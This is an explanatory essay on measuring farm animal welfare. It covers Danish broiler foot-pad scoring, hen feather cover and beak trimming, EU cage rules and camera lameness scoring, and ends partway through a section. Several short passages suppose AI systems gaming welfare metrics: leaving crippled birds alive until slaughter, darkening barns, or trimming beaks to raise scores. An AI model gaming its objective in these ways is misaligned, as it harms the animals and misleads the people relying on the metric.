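Denmark took its three-step scale for foot damage from Sweden. *Bedømmelse af trædepudesundhed* (Smith, 2025), a presentation by a vet in the Danish meat inspection service, explains how inspectors use it. A foot with score 0 has no damage, or slight discolouration no bigger than a match head. Score 1 means superficial damage, and score 2 means an ulcer, a scab or a burn that reaches the tissue under the skin. Inspectors cut across the pad when they can't tell whether a dark crust hides a wound.

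Inspectors take one foot from each of 50 birds in the first third of the flock to be slaughtered, and from 50 more in the last third. The flock's score is

$$S = 0.5\,n_1 + 2\,n_2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of feet with scores 1 and 2. It runs from 0 to 200. Dutch slaughterhouses use an equivalent formula, according to *Effects of season, catching method, and thinning on carcass quality*.

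The consequences appear in the broiler regulations of the Danish Veterinary and Food Administration (Fødevarestyrelsen), *Bekendtgørelse om dyrevelfærdsmæssige mindstekrav til hold af slagtekyllinger og rugeægsproduktion*.

| Flock score | What officials do |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | Nothing |
| 41–80 | Tell the producer to fix the problem, and report the farm to the veterinary unit if the next flock from the same barn also scores above 40 |
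| 81–200 | Report the farm to the veterinary unit at once |

The veterinary unit can visit the farm, order improvements and demand a written plan. If the problems are serious or keep recurring, or the producer ignores an order, the unit can cut the barn's maximum stocking density (the live weight of birds per square metre of floor). It can set the maximum below 25 kg per square metre only in very special cases. Producers can regain the higher limit by showing that they have fixed the problem, which officials check partly against new foot scores.

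A flock can have many sore feet without anyone having to act. If 20 of the 100 feet inspected have ulcers and the other 80 are perfect, the score is 40, which requires no action.

### A steep fall in lesions

*Temporal changes and risk factors for foot-pad dermatitis in Danish broilers* (Kyvsgaard, Jensen and colleagues, 2013) found that flock scores fell sharply between 2002 and 2005 and changed very little in the following years. *Trædepudesvidninger hos slagtekyllinger* (Forkman, Lassen and colleagues, 2013), an official project summary, reports that scores had more than halved by 2005. Fødevarestyrelsen's *Fakta om opgørelse af trædepudesvidninger hos danske slagtekyllinger* (2022) gives figures for conventional flocks over a longer period.

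| Flock score | Flocks in 2003 | Flocks from June 2021 to May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 30% | 94% |
| 41–80 | 35% | 4% |
| 81–200 | 35% | 2% |

Sweden's experience suggests that the scoring itself doesn't deserve all the credit. Svensk Fågel (2026), the Swedish poultry industry's association, has run a similar programme since 1994 and also cuts stocking density for producers with repeatedly high scores. The average score dropped from 43 to 30 in a year but was still 33 in 2013. It then fell to 11 by 2017 and was 5 in 2025. Measuring feet and threatening producers with lower densities evidently did not prevent nearly two decades of little progress.

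### What producers changed

Forkman and colleagues interviewed ten Danish producers in 2011 about why the programme had worked. Most had come to accept it, though several said they had at first rejected it as yet another regulation. Some hadn't noticed the sores before the programme began, but once they did, they agreed that the sores mattered, because they thought of welfare mainly as freedom from pain and injury.

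Some of the remedies were cheap, such as repairing dripping drinkers or reducing the humidity in the barn. Some producers bought straw-burning boilers, which also improved their farms' finances. Since a flock takes only about 40 days to raise, a producer could try one change, see the next foot score and try another. The gradual introduction of the rules also gave producers time to do this.

At about the same time, slaughterhouses discovered that they could sell undamaged chicken feet in China, and they began paying producers more for flocks with fewer lesions. Forkman and colleagues doubt that the programme would have been as successful without this market. The payments may also help explain why so many flocks score well below 40, even though the regulations offer no further reward for reducing scores below that level.

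Ten interviews can't establish how much each of these factors contributed. The sample also left out anyone who had quit chicken farming in the previous ten years, and the rules may have led some of them to quit.

### Stocking density and sore feet

Kyvsgaard and colleagues combined slaughterhouse scores with farm records and found that stocking density was only weakly associated with lesions, so limiting density instead of scoring feet might have done little to make feet healthier. Scores were worse when the litter was in poor condition, when it was straw rather than wood shavings or peat, and in winter. They were also worse in flocks that were older at slaughter or had gained weight slowly.

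Crowding can still damage feet. *Fast- and slower-growing broilers respond similarly to a reduction in stocking density* (van der Eijk, van Harn and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of 22,720 birds kept in 32 pens at densities of 24, 30, 36 or 42 kg per square metre. Footpad dermatitis was less common at lower densities, especially in the fast-growing breed.

These results could differ because the experiment covered a wide range of densities and kept other conditions similar, whereas on real farms a producer with a crowded barn may also have better ventilation. The Danish sanctions could also hide the effect of crowding. If officials reduce the density in barns where birds have bad feet, some of the worst feet will come from barns with plenty of room.

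A slightly lower density limit would probably have improved the birds' feet much less than drier litter. Danish regulations require litter with a dry, loose surface, but an inspector who visits a barn sees only that day's litter. The condition of a bird's feet is evidence of what it has been standing on for weeks. Scoring feet also lets each producer look for the cause in their own barn, which may be a leaking pipe or damp air.

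Birds need room to move for reasons unrelated to their feet. A weak link between density and foot lesions is therefore very little evidence about how much room they should have, and it doesn't mean that regulators can safely drop density limits.

### Severe lesions that inspectors missed

The long decline in the official scores may make them look more accurate than they were. Lund, Nielsen and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the Danish footpad lesion surveillance in conventional and organic broilers*, collected 1,799 feet from 18 flocks after inspectors had scored them, and rescored them in a laboratory. Agreement on severe lesions was 0.31 for conventional birds and 0.05 for organic ones, where 1 is perfect. They concluded that inspectors missed a large proportion of severe lesions.

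Surface inspection detected only three in four of the severe lesions that the laboratory found by also cutting into the foot pad. Lesions on organic birds also looked different from those on conventional birds, for which the Swedish researchers had designed the scale.

But the scale can work better than it did at the slaughterhouse. In *Inter-rater agreement in visual assessment of footpad dermatitis in Danish broiler chickens* (2017), two independent raters scored 1,599 feet and agreed closely with each other. The official inspectors found the same proportion of healthy feet as the raters did, but they gave more of the damaged feet a score of 1 and fewer a score of 2. The inspectors' flock scores ranged from 8 to 107, while the raters' ranged from 5 to 163.

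Once a year, each inspector sends 100 frozen feet to a researcher, who scores them again. Smith reports little disagreement, and says it concerns borderline cases between scores 1 and 2. This is only limited reassurance, because the inspectors know the researcher will check these feet, unlike most of the feet they score, and because mistakes between 1 and 2 change a flock's score the most. A flock with 40 severe and 20 mild lesions scores 90, so officials must report it immediately. If the inspector calls ten of the severe lesions mild, the score is 75 and the producer gets advice.

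Two trained people can score the same feet very differently. *Vurdering af Meyn Footpadinspection System* (Hviid, 2016) describes two official assessors at one slaughterhouse who scored the same 320 feet several hours apart and under somewhat different conditions. One found 77 severe lesions and the other found 22. Their overall scores per 100 feet were about 68 and 41, respectively.

Even perfect scoring would leave the luck of the sample. Suppose 40% of a flock's feet have severe lesions and 20% have mild ones, so the flock's true score is 90. If inspectors pick 100 feet at random, the standard deviation of the score is

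$$\sqrt{100\,(0.2 \times 0.5^2 + 0.4 \times 2^2 - 0.9^2)} \approx 9.2.$$

This flock would score 80 or less about one time in seven and avoid an immediate report. Smith says the samples are far too small to be more than a guide to which farms officials should contact. That is a sensible use, but slaughterhouses also use foot lesions to decide what to pay.

A camera could examine nearly every bird. Hviid tested one that two slaughterhouses had bought. After some adjustments, it could score 85–90% of the birds in a flock, but it gave lower scores than the inspectors and missed all three flocks that they had placed above 80. In a closer comparison, its agreement with an expert (weighted kappa) was 0.17 at one slaughterhouse and 0.42 at the other, against 0.55 to 0.73 for the human assessors. After the manufacturer retuned the software to match the expert's scores, agreement rose to 0.59 and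 0.66. The larger sample would remove most of the luck in which birds are examined, but the camera still can't cut into a pad, and, like the pain-recognition systems, it would reproduce the expert's consistent mistakes.

These errors probably don't account for the long decline. If inspectors had always missed the same share of severe lesions, scores would have been too low in 2003 as well, and the improvement would still be real. For the improvement to be false, inspectors would have had to become much more lenient. For example, to lower the score of a flock with 60 severe lesions from 120 to 80, an inspector would have to call 27 of them mild. It is more likely that the recent figures are too low and more than 2% of flocks should score above 80.

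### Error or gaming

A hurried inspector can miss an ulcer whether or not anything depends on the score, so missed lesions alone are not evidence of gaming. Danish inspectors also work for the state or under its supervision, so they have less obvious reason to cheat than the nursing home staff who filled in forms about their own residents.

Lund, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the Danish surveillance of footpad lesions*, compared the two samples of 50 feet from each of 11,628 flocks. They found signs of selection bias, especially in flocks with middling scores, and suggested that inspectors might not be picking feet randomly enough.

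This pattern has an innocent explanation, although it might look suspicious because middling flocks are the ones in which a few well-chosen feet could keep a producer below a threshold. Which feet an inspector picks up hardly matters when almost all of them are healthy, but taking whichever are closest can change the score a lot in a flock with a mixture of healthy and ulcerated feet.

An auditor could test for gaming by looking at scores near the thresholds. Haste alone would be a poor explanation if far more flocks scored 39 or 40 than 41 or 42. The auditor could also choose birds by random number and rescore their feet without knowing the official result. If the official scores were too low mainly for flocks whose rescored feet put them just above a threshold, deliberate leniency would be a more plausible explanation than poor eyesight.

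The Danish authorities also have no foot scores for broilers exported for slaughter, which numbered about 19 million in 2021, roughly 16% of the total. Producers may export birds for ordinary commercial reasons, but if one exported its flocks with the worst feet, the national figures would improve without any bird being better off.

### What healthy feet leave out

*On-farm study of walking ability in conventional broilers* (Riber, Wurtz and Thodberg, 2025) assessed how 3,517 conventional birds walked in the summer and autumn of 2022, when 94% of conventional flocks had recently been scoring 40 or less for their feet. Only about 5% of the birds walked normally, most had slight or moderate defects, and 6% were obviously lame. In a Norwegian study, *Lameness and its relationship with health and production measures in broiler chickens* (Granquist, Vasdal and colleagues, 2019), 19% of 7,500 birds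 were moderately or severely lame.

Across the 50 Norwegian flocks, those with worse foot scores tended to walk worse. But the final statistical model omitted footpad dermatitis, which added little information once the model included burns on the hock (the joint above the foot), dirty feathers, litter type, body weight and the share of carcasses that inspectors rejected.

Foot scores may be an even worse guide to the harm done by rapid growth. In Kyvsgaard's data, flocks that gained weight slowly had worse feet, perhaps because sick birds both grow slowly and produce wetter droppings. The foot score therefore gives producers no reason to avoid fast growth. Yet Riber and colleagues found that each extra 100 grams of body weight raised the odds of obvious lameness by 22% in conventional birds.

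These are large omissions. When the European Commission (2005) consulted on its proposed broiler rules, animal welfare organisations said the most important problems were rapid growth and the leg disorders that come with it, high stocking densities, and the restricted feeding of breeding birds. In Sweden, where the average foot score is now 5, Svensk Fågel reports that 95% of barn units are approved for the programme's maximum density of 36 kg per square metre. Because inspectors score the feet of dead birds, they can't tell whether the birds scratched, bathed in dust or could rest without others climbing over them.

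Rules about how chickens are housed can prevent some of the worst ways to get healthy feet. Confining birds to mesh platforms, for example, would be illegal in Denmark, because the barn must have litter throughout the flock's life and only floor with litter counts towards the space per bird. These requirements protect the birds' access to litter, which the foot score doesn't measure.

### Trading low mortality for higher density

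The EU's broiler directive, 2007/43/EC, also links an outcome to stocking density, but uses the outcome to relax a limit. Fødevarestyrelsen applies the directive in Denmark with three maximum densities.

| Maximum density | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 33 kg per square metre | The basic rules on litter, light and care |
| 39 kg | Equipment that keeps ammonia, carbon dioxide, heat and humidity within set limits |
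| 42 kg | The same equipment, no serious or repeated welfare problems in the past two years, approved industry guidelines and low mortality |

For the top density, the share of birds that died has to stay below

$$1\% + 0.06\% \times \text{age at slaughter in days}$$

in each of the last seven flocks checked from that barn. For birds slaughtered at 35 days, the limit is 3.1%, or 930 deaths in a flock of 30,000. Officials can excuse a higher figure if the producer wasn't to blame. Denmark also limits the average over three flocks to 40 kg.

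A bad foot score can lead to more room for later flocks, while the mortality rule can reduce their room if few birds have died. A 2 kg bird has about 606 square centimetres of floor at the lowest limit on stocking density, slightly less than a sheet of A4 paper, and 476 at the highest.

The argument for this is that a skilled producer may keep birds in better condition at 42 kg per square metre than a careless one does at 33. Granquist and colleagues cite research suggesting that a barn's environment can matter more than density. The reward also gives producers a reason to prevent disease. Deaths are easier to verify than lameness, because officials can compare the producer's records with the number of birds that arrive for slaughter.

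But low mortality shows only that few birds died. Granquist and colleagues found no association between a flock's mortality and its lameness, so producers could qualify for the top density even if their birds walk badly. The two-year condition helps because inspectors may find other problems, including bad feet, but it helps less if they miss severe lesions. Once mortality is below the limit, producers gain no extra density by reducing it further.

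The mortality figure also includes birds that staff kill because they are sick or injured. If it left them out, a producer could lower the figure by killing sick birds before they died. Including them gives producers an incentive to keep suffering birds alive until slaughter. Killing a bird with ulcerated feet can improve the foot score, because the bird never reaches the sample, but it raises the mortality figure.

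Danish regulations require staff either to start suitable treatment for sick and injured birds or to kill them immediately, but with tens of thousands of birds in a barn, nobody outside the farm can easily check that they do. If developers rewarded an AI system for the weight of chicken a barn produced, and let it decide which birds to kill, it could learn to leave crippled birds alive until they were collected for slaughter.

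## Feather cover, beak trimming and cages in laying hens

A laying hen may live for well over a year, so an assessor can judge her condition from her feathers while she is alive. Hens usually lose feathers because other hens peck them out. This hurts, and a bald hen gets cold and eats more. In 2011, two British farm assurance schemes, which certify that farms meet their standards, began scoring feather loss in their yearly audits. Feather loss fell by about a third within a year, without the sanctions that Danish officials can impose for sore feet. But hens may also keep their feathers because someone has cut off the tips of their beaks, and hens with good feather cover may still be kept in cages.

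### Fifty hens per flock

The programme, AssureWel, was a joint project of the University of Bristol, the Soil Association (which certifies organic farms) and the RSPCA (an animal charity, which owned the much larger Freedom Food scheme). Main, Mullan and colleagues (2012) explain in *Welfare outcomes assessment in laying hen farm assurance schemes* how they designed it. An audit could take only about half an hour longer than before, and catching hens would have been slow and panicked some flocks. Assessors therefore looked at five hens, without catching them, in each of ten places in the barn and outdoors. They scored feather loss on two parts of the body: 0 for little or no loss, 2 for a bare patch at least five centimetres across, and 1 for anything in between.

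Nobody picked up the birds, so they couldn't be checked for a broken keel (breastbone), a common and painful injury that a hen can have even when her feathers are undamaged.

Mullan, Szmaragd and colleagues (2016), in *Animal welfare initiatives improve feather cover of cage-free laying hens*, report the results.

| Share of hens with feather loss | First year (830 farms) | Second year (743 farms) |
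|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, any | 31.8% | 20.8% |
| Head and neck, severe | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Back and vent, any | 33.1% | 22.7% |
| Back and vent, severe | 12.6% | 8.3% |

If all 18 million cage-free hens in Britain improved as much, about 1.8 million more of them had a full set of feathers.

Assessors recorded scores, but they were also trained to discuss bad results in ways that make farmers want to act on them. They could hand out guides to reducing feather loss and, later, show farmers how their flocks compared with others of the same age. If a farm was in the worst quarter, they were also encouraged to check whether it had broken any of the scheme's rules on resources. But the national accreditation body didn't let them give advice tailored to the farm, because they had to remain impartial.

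In the second year, 59% of the 662 farmers the assessors asked said they had made changes to improve welfare. Some had bought straw bales, which animal welfare scientists thought very likely to help, and others had hung up old CDs, which hens probably soon stop noticing.

### What caused the improvement?

AssureWel had no control group, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement it caused. The whole egg industry was worried about feather pecking at the time. Large companies had their own monitoring programmes, researchers were publishing advice, and the government was planning to ban beak trimming, which gave farmers a strong reason to learn how to manage hens with whole beaks. Feather loss may also have been falling already before 2011, but nobody was measuring it on this scale then.

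Some other explanations are easier to reject. Feather loss also fell among the 329 farms that the schemes assessed in both years, so the improvement didn't come just from auditing better farms in the second year. The share of flocks with trimmed beaks was 79% in each year, so more trimming doesn't explain it either. For the first few months, assessors left out the vent, the area under the tail, so the earlier figures for that region are probably a little low, which would hide some of the improvement.

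Mullan and colleagues looked for links between the changes farmers reported making and changes in their flocks' feather cover, and found only one. Head and neck damage fell by 13.7 percentage points more (95% CI 2.6 to 24.8) on farms that had added things to peck at indoors than on farms that had not. The effect may be real, but the researchers tested many links, so this one could have appeared by chance. It is also odd that the effect was on the head and neck, where they suspect that hens lose some feathers by rubbing against equipment.

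An earlier study that Mullan and colleagues describe provides better evidence that advice can work. Researchers helped the farmers of 53 free-range flocks choose from 46 ways of preventing pecking, and those flocks had significantly less feather damage than 47 comparison flocks. But the researchers tailored their advice to each farm, which AssureWel's assessors weren't allowed to do. The schemes could have tested their own approach by scoring every farm but telling only a random half of the farmers their results in the first year.

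A sample of 50 hens per farm was enough to track the whole scheme but too small to judge a single farm reliably. If a third of a large flock has lost feathers, a random sample of 50 could easily give any figure from 20% to 47%. Across more than a thousand farms those errors mostly cancel out, and Main and colleagues calculated that the margin of error for Freedom Food as a whole was less than one percentage point. Because the figures for single farms were so imprecise, the schemes didn't set a maximum level of feather loss, though Mullan and colleagues thought a maximum might have pushed farmers harder.

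Assessors also differed in how they scored. When groups of five to eight people scored the same 50 hens during training, the highest and lowest estimates in a group were on average 22 points apart. These differences also tend to cancel out across many farms, but a shared shift towards leniency would not. The extra training that assessors had in the second year could have caused such a shift. A fall of ten points is large for a shift of this kind, but nobody rescored a sample of hens from the first year to rule it out.

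### Trimming the beak

Feather pecking seems to be misdirected foraging, so the kindest remedy is to give hens something better to peck. Removing the sharp tip of the beak is quicker, and is usually done when the chick is a few days old.

Trimming seems to protect feathers. In AssureWel's data, flocks with trimmed beaks had three times the odds of untrimmed flocks of having no feather loss on the back and vent, and five times the odds of having no severe loss there. There was no such difference for the head and neck. These comparisons were not randomised, but most of the earlier research that Mullan and colleagues cite also links trimming to less pecking or less damage.

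Beak trimming also injures the bird. A hen uses her beak to feel as well as to eat, and its tip has many nerve endings. Breward and Gentle (1985), in *Neuroma formation and abnormal afferent nerve discharges after partial beak amputation*, found tangled masses of regrowing nerve in the stumps of trimmed beaks. The nerves fired spontaneously, much as damaged nerves do in people with pain after an amputation. Gentle and other colleagues later found that hens used their beaks less for weeks after trimming, as one would expect if the beaks hurt.

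Those experiments don't reflect current practice very well. Many hatcheries now treat the beak with infrared light soon after hatching, and the tip softens and wears away over the following weeks. McKeegan and Philbey (2012), in *Chronic neurophysiological and anatomical changes associated with infra-red beak treatment*, found no neuromas or abnormal nerve activity in birds treated this way, so lasting pain is probably uncommon when hatcheries do it carefully. The treatment still wounds the chick and leaves her, as an adult, with a blunter beak for preening and removing parasites.

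Suppose trimming costs each hen $c$ in welfare, losing feathers costs a hen $d$, and trimming lowers the share of hens that lose feathers by $\Delta p$. If there are only these two effects, trimming makes the average hen better off when

$$\Delta p \times d > c.$$

Trimming that saves 20 hens in every 100 from feather loss is justified only if being pecked bald is more than five times as bad as having a trimmed beak. This may well be true in a flock where hens peck each other to death, but it is less likely in one with a few bare patches. A system rewarded for feather cover in effect sets $c$, the harm of trimming, at zero, so it would trim every flock in which trimming reduced feather loss at all.

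The inequality also assumes that nothing else in the barn can change. EU law prohibits trimming in principle but lets member states permit it to prevent pecking, which leaves farmers little reason to look for other ways to prevent it. Britain had similar rules and planned to ban trimming in 2016 unless trials showed serious welfare problems in untrimmed flocks. Egg producers' organisations lobbied against the ban, and ministers dropped it in late 2015.

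AssureWel's assessors recorded whether each flock had trimmed beaks and counted any birds that had lost more than a third of the beak. A buyer could then see when two flocks had equally good feathers but only one had untrimmed beaks. An AI system's objective could include the same information, but only if its designer had thought to include it. A system could also improve its figures by changing which birds get scored. For example, it could send hens to slaughter sooner, because feather loss increases with age.

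It could also choose a different breed of hen. In the AssureWel data, flocks of Hyline, a common commercial breed, had less damage to the back and vent than flocks of the most common breed, and flocks of British Blacktail had more. Mullan and colleagues recommend selecting breeds carefully, which seems right. If some hens have less desire to pull out feathers, keeping those hens is better than cutting the beaks of the others. But it's not obvious how far breeders should be allowed to go in selecting for this.

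### The blind hen

Some chickens are born blind because of a hereditary condition, and they seem to peck each other less and mind crowding less than sighted birds. A company could breed a whole flock of them. Paul Thompson, in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008), calls this the blind chicken problem. He argues that mainstream theories of what we owe to animals support blinding the birds if it reduces their suffering, while most people feel strongly that it would be wrong but have trouble explaining why.

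The argument for breeding blind hens is that if welfare is how an animal feels, and a blind hen feels better than a sighted hen would in the same barn, then the blind hen has better welfare. She never had sight, so nobody has taken it from her. In this respect, breeding a blind hen is easier to defend than trimming a beak, which wounds a chick that already exists.

One reply is that a blind hen may not feel better. She might peck less because she can't find her target, or sit still because she is afraid to move. Fewer attacks would be good for her neighbours but weak evidence about her own state, just as a baby's relaxed face is weak evidence that sugar has relieved the baby's pain.

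If the hen really is calmer, though, people on the two sides may be making different comparisons. Dust-bathing, in which a hen works loose litter through her feathers, is a simpler example than sight. Suppose a hen gains 3 units of welfare if she can dust-bathe and loses 2 if she wants to but can't. A breeder then develops a hen with no desire to dust-bathe.

| Hen | Distress | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
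| Ordinary hen with litter | 0 | +3 |
| Ordinary hen on bare wire | 2 | −2 |
| Hen bred without the desire, on bare wire | 0 | 0 |

A defender of altering the hen compares 0 with −2 and sees an improvement, while a critic compares it with +3 and sees a loss. Both are right, so the relevant comparison depends on whether the hen could realistically have had litter. An AI system that minimised distress would rate providing litter and altering the hen equally, and would pick whichever was cheaper.

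The same reasoning applies to sight. A sighted hen in a decent barn can watch her flockmates, find food and choose where to perch. Blindness removes the stress of seeing too many birds, but it also removes the benefits of sight. It might also make things worse in the long run, because a company whose hens tolerated crowding could add more birds until the hens no longer tolerated it.

The case is harder when nothing pleasant is lost. Bernard Rollin argued in *The Frankenstein Syndrome* (1995) that engineered animals should be no worse off than the stock they came from. He later imagined a hen who got her satisfaction from laying an egg in a cage instead of from building a nest. She would score +3 on bare wire in the table. Rollin thought changing the housing would be better, but he didn't think changing the hen's nature would wrong her.

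*Brave New Birds* (Bovenkerk, Brom and van den Bergh, 2002) defends the idea of animal integrity, which holds that people can violate an animal's wholeness without making it suffer. This explains the common reaction to the blind hen better than an appeal to her feelings does. But integrity is hard to define. Breeders have already changed chickens enormously, and few people object to breeding a calmer hen, even though this also removes something her ancestors had.

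It seems best to count a gain from removing a capacity only when nobody could have provided for it instead, and also to count what the animal loses. By that standard, blinding hens to fit them into a crowded barn is a bad choice, because people can build less crowded barns. The argument against Rollin's contented hen is much weaker, and someone who cares only about feelings should probably accept such a hen.

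A closed-loop controller could produce something like the blind hen without any breeding. Farmers often dim the lights when hens start pecking each other, so a controller rewarded for feather cover might learn to keep the barn so dark that the hens could barely see. EU rules require enough light for hens to see one another clearly and explore their surroundings. This is an input floor, a minimum that the system may not go below however good its scores are. It protects hens even if the controller's designer never considered their eyesight.

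### Measuring opportunities for a good life

Feather loss can show that something has gone wrong, but a hen with all her feathers may still be bored. Few outcome measures can detect that a hen is enjoying herself. In *Economic and Welfare Impacts of Providing Good Life Opportunities to Farm Animals*, Stokes, Mullan and colleagues (2020) write that researchers have not agreed on one that would work on commercial farms. They took up a suggestion from the Farm Animal Welfare Council, a British advisory body, to instead measure what hens are offered. This means counting resources that hens value but don't need for survival or reproduction, including a choice between different kinds of the same resource.

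Trained assessors visited 49 cage-free farms in Britain in the winter of 2013–14 and scored each on 13 needs, such as dust-bathing, nesting choices, food choices and the outdoor environment. A farm got 0 for a need if it did no more than the law and codes of practice required, and up to 3 for doing much better, so the maximum was 39. The average was 12.6, and the best farm got 24. Nearly all the farms scored above 0 for the hens' social experiences, but only nine did for mental stimulation.

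On the same visits, the assessors recorded outcomes, including feather loss, deaths in the previous flock and whether the hens were flighty. They also watched each flock for about five minutes and rated it on 15 descriptions, such as "content", "bored" and "fearful". Stokes and colleagues combined these ratings into a score for the flock's mood.

| Outcome | Correlation with the total resource score |
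|---|---|
| Better mood | 0.36 |
| Wetter, more compacted litter | −0.36 |
| Flightier hens | −0.34 |
| More deaths in the previous flock | −0.22 |
| Feather loss, back and vent | −0.09 |
| Feather loss, head and neck | 0.12 |

With 49 farms, only the first three are statistically significant. Farms that offered more had drier litter and hens that seemed calmer and happier, but the hens' feathers were no better.

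The link with mood is modest, since a correlation of 0.36 means resource scores account for about 13% of the variation in mood between flocks. It may also partly reflect bias, because the assessors had seen the straw bales and trees before or while they judged how the hens felt, and a nice barn could have made the hens seem more content. Someone who knew nothing about the farm could have avoided this bias by rating the hens from video with the background hidden.

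The lack of a link between resources for pleasure and feather cover may also be misleading. About three-quarters of the flocks had trimmed beaks, which would limit feather damage even where hens had little to do besides peck each other. Farms with more of these resources were less likely to trim, so their hens were more likely to have intact beaks but perhaps had less reason to peck each other, and the two effects could have cancelled out. A fair test would analyse farms that trimmed separately from those that didn't, but 49 farms are too few for that.

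A feather score and a resource score evidently measure different things, and a farm can do well on only one of them. A designer who wants hens to have good lives as well as uninjured skin can't rely on the feather score alone.

A system could game the resource score as well. Stokes and colleagues estimated the cost of each step and found that farms could raise their scores by an average of 97% without spending more, by choosing steps more economically. They present this as good news, and it may be. Eleven of the steps cost less than 5p per dozen eggs, while a perfect score would cost about £27 per dozen. An AI system rewarded for the total would buy the eleven cheap steps first. But the score gives every need the same weight, and nobody has shown that a hen does. If she cares much more about one expensive resource than about several cheap ones, getting the highest score for a given budget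 won't give her the best life that budget could buy.

### Why governments ban cages instead of scoring hens

Regulators require some inputs directly because they matter greatly and leave little trace on the body. From 2012, the EU's 1999 directive on laying hens banned bare "battery" cages, which had no litter, nest or perch. A hen in one could still have decent feathers, lay plenty of eggs and live as long as a hen in a barn, so an inspector who scored only her body might have found nothing wrong.

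The enriched cages that replaced them must have a nest, a perch and some litter, but the perch is usually a few centimetres off the floor, and the litter may be a sprinkling of feed on a mat. Hens often make dust-bathing movements on the wire without any dust. A camera trained to count those movements would count this as bathing, so even an outcome measure aimed at the right behaviour can miss the lack of dust.

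A ban on cages is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a barn has them, and a farmer can't hide them during an inspection or attribute them to bad weather. A skilled farmer may well keep broilers' feet healthy in a crowded barn, but no farmer can give hens room to fly several metres inside a cage.

The main argument against banning cages is that a ban guarantees very little. All the farms in AssureWel were cage-free, and in the first year about a third of their hens had lost feathers. A hen who pecks can reach thousands of others in a barn, rather than the few she would share a cage with. As egg producers sometimes point out, a badly run barn may well be worse for hens than a well-run enriched cage. Outcomes should therefore still be measured after the cages have gone, but this is a poor reason to keep them. Better management can reduce pecking in a barn, but it can't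 give caged hens much of what a barn offers.

### The EU's planned reform

About 135 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU's flock, were in enriched cages in 2025. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has been promising to address this since 2021.

In June 2021, after about 1.4 million people supported a petition called End the Cage Age, the European Commission said it would propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023, for hens and the other farmed animals the petition covered. It missed the deadline. When the organisers asked for a new date, the Commission replied in February 2024 that it still meant to act, but it didn't give a date, and the organisers went to court. Apelblat (2026), in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*, reports that they also asked to see the Commission's file after reports of lobbying by the farming industry.

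On 25 November 2026 the General Court of the European Union ruled for the organisers on the main point. According to its press release, *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), the Commission broke the law by failing to set a new timeline. The court refused the request to see the file, and either side can still appeal on points of law.

Under the judgment, the Commission has a duty to publish a timeline only as long as it still intends to act, so in principle it could escape the duty by openly abandoning the plan. The judges didn't rule that cages are unlawful or that the Commission must ban them, so the judgment is narrower than some headlines suggested.

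By then the European Commission had set a new deadline. Its *EU strategy on livestock*, published in July 2026, announced that the Commission would propose new rules for laying hens and broilers by the end of the year. The rules would phase out cages, introduce "practical on-farm welfare indicators", end the systematic killing of male chicks and set equivalent requirements for imports. A similar proposal for pigs is due by mid-2027.

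As of 5 December 2026 the Commission hadn't published the proposal for hens. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that it was expected on 9 December and describes a leaked draft:

- New or refurbished units would have to be cage-free within one year of the law taking effect.
- Existing cage farms would have 12 years to convert, which means until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028.
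- Hatcheries would have five years to stop routinely killing male chicks, or ten if they export chicks outside the EU.

The Commission estimates in the draft that each egg would cost about 0.3 euro cents more to produce, and that sparing the male chicks would account for a third of the increase. The draft could change before publication, and the European Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on the final law.

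Campaigners call 12 years far too long. Farmers replace their hens about every 18 months, so about eight more flocks could pass through a cage before its owner had to remove it. The argument for waiting is that farmers have borrowed money to build the cages. Research commissioned by farmers' organisations, which the Commission cites as an example, puts the investment needed for laying hens at €2.6 billion. Spread over 15 years, that is less than a fifth of a cent per egg, so the cost to shoppers hardly seems to justify the delay. The delay is easier to justify for small producers who can't get loans, and the Commission is exploring cheaper credit for them.

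Much less is known about the indicators. *Update on EU animal welfare activities* (Ralchev, 2026), a presentation by a Commission official, reports that a study to identify measures and build agreement on them began in March 2025 and was due to take 18 months. In the Commission's public consultation, 53% of companies and business associations thought indicators would help considerably with monitoring and enforcement. This support is lukewarm, though about as many (54%) considered it important to phase out cages for certain animals.

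How much the indicators help hens will depend largely on whether they apply to caged flocks during the 12 years, when the ban itself will do nothing for most of those birds, and on what inspectors count. Farmers moving hens out of cages will have to manage pecking in much larger groups. If the law holds them responsible for feather loss but not for trimmed beaks, many will order chicks with trimmed beaks, and their flocks will still score well on feather cover.

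## Cameras that score lameness on farms

AssureWel's assessors looked at 50 hens per flock once a year, whereas a camera above a passageway can film every cow in a dairy herd each time she leaves the milking parlour. DairyReporter's *M&S backs AI-powered herd monitoring as part of dairy welfare drive* (2026) reports that Marks and Spencer, a British retailer, is introducing such cameras on all 46 farms that supply its milk. The cameras use software from a company called CattleEye to detect lameness, among other things. According to a review, *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals*, about 20–30% of cows in commercial dairy herds are lame.

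### From video to a score

Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection*, explain how CattleEye scores a cow. The camera needs about two seconds of video, or at least 40 frames. The software then works in four steps:

1. It finds the cow's outline and follows it from frame to frame.
2. It identifies her by her coat pattern and the shape of her head.
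3. It marks reference points on her body and records how they move.
4. It passes these positions to a neural network, which gives her a score from 0 (walks well) to 100 (walks very badly).

Every 25 points on CattleEye's scale corresponds to one grade on the 0-to-3 scale that British assessors use, and a cow who scores 50 or more counts as lame. CattleEye has not disclosed the network that produces the scores, as *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows* points out, so outsiders can't check which movements raise a cow's score.

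The scores go to the farmer, who can put a cow on the list for the hoof trimmer or call the vet. On the Marks and Spencer farms, the system also tracks body condition, lying time, feeding time and social interactions, and produces a "cow comfort score" that vets can use too. The system only advises people. During trials, farmers changed the bedding of individual cows, redesigned some stalls and adjusted feeding schedules so that cows spent less time standing.

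### How the camera compares with a vet

Marks and Spencer says the algorithm performs as well as a trained welfare assessor, according to FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026). This is roughly true for lameness, but trained assessors often disagree and miss many painful feet.

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues compared the camera with two vets on 903 cows. The table shows how often each pair agreed on whether a cow was lame, and their agreement corrected for chance (kappa).

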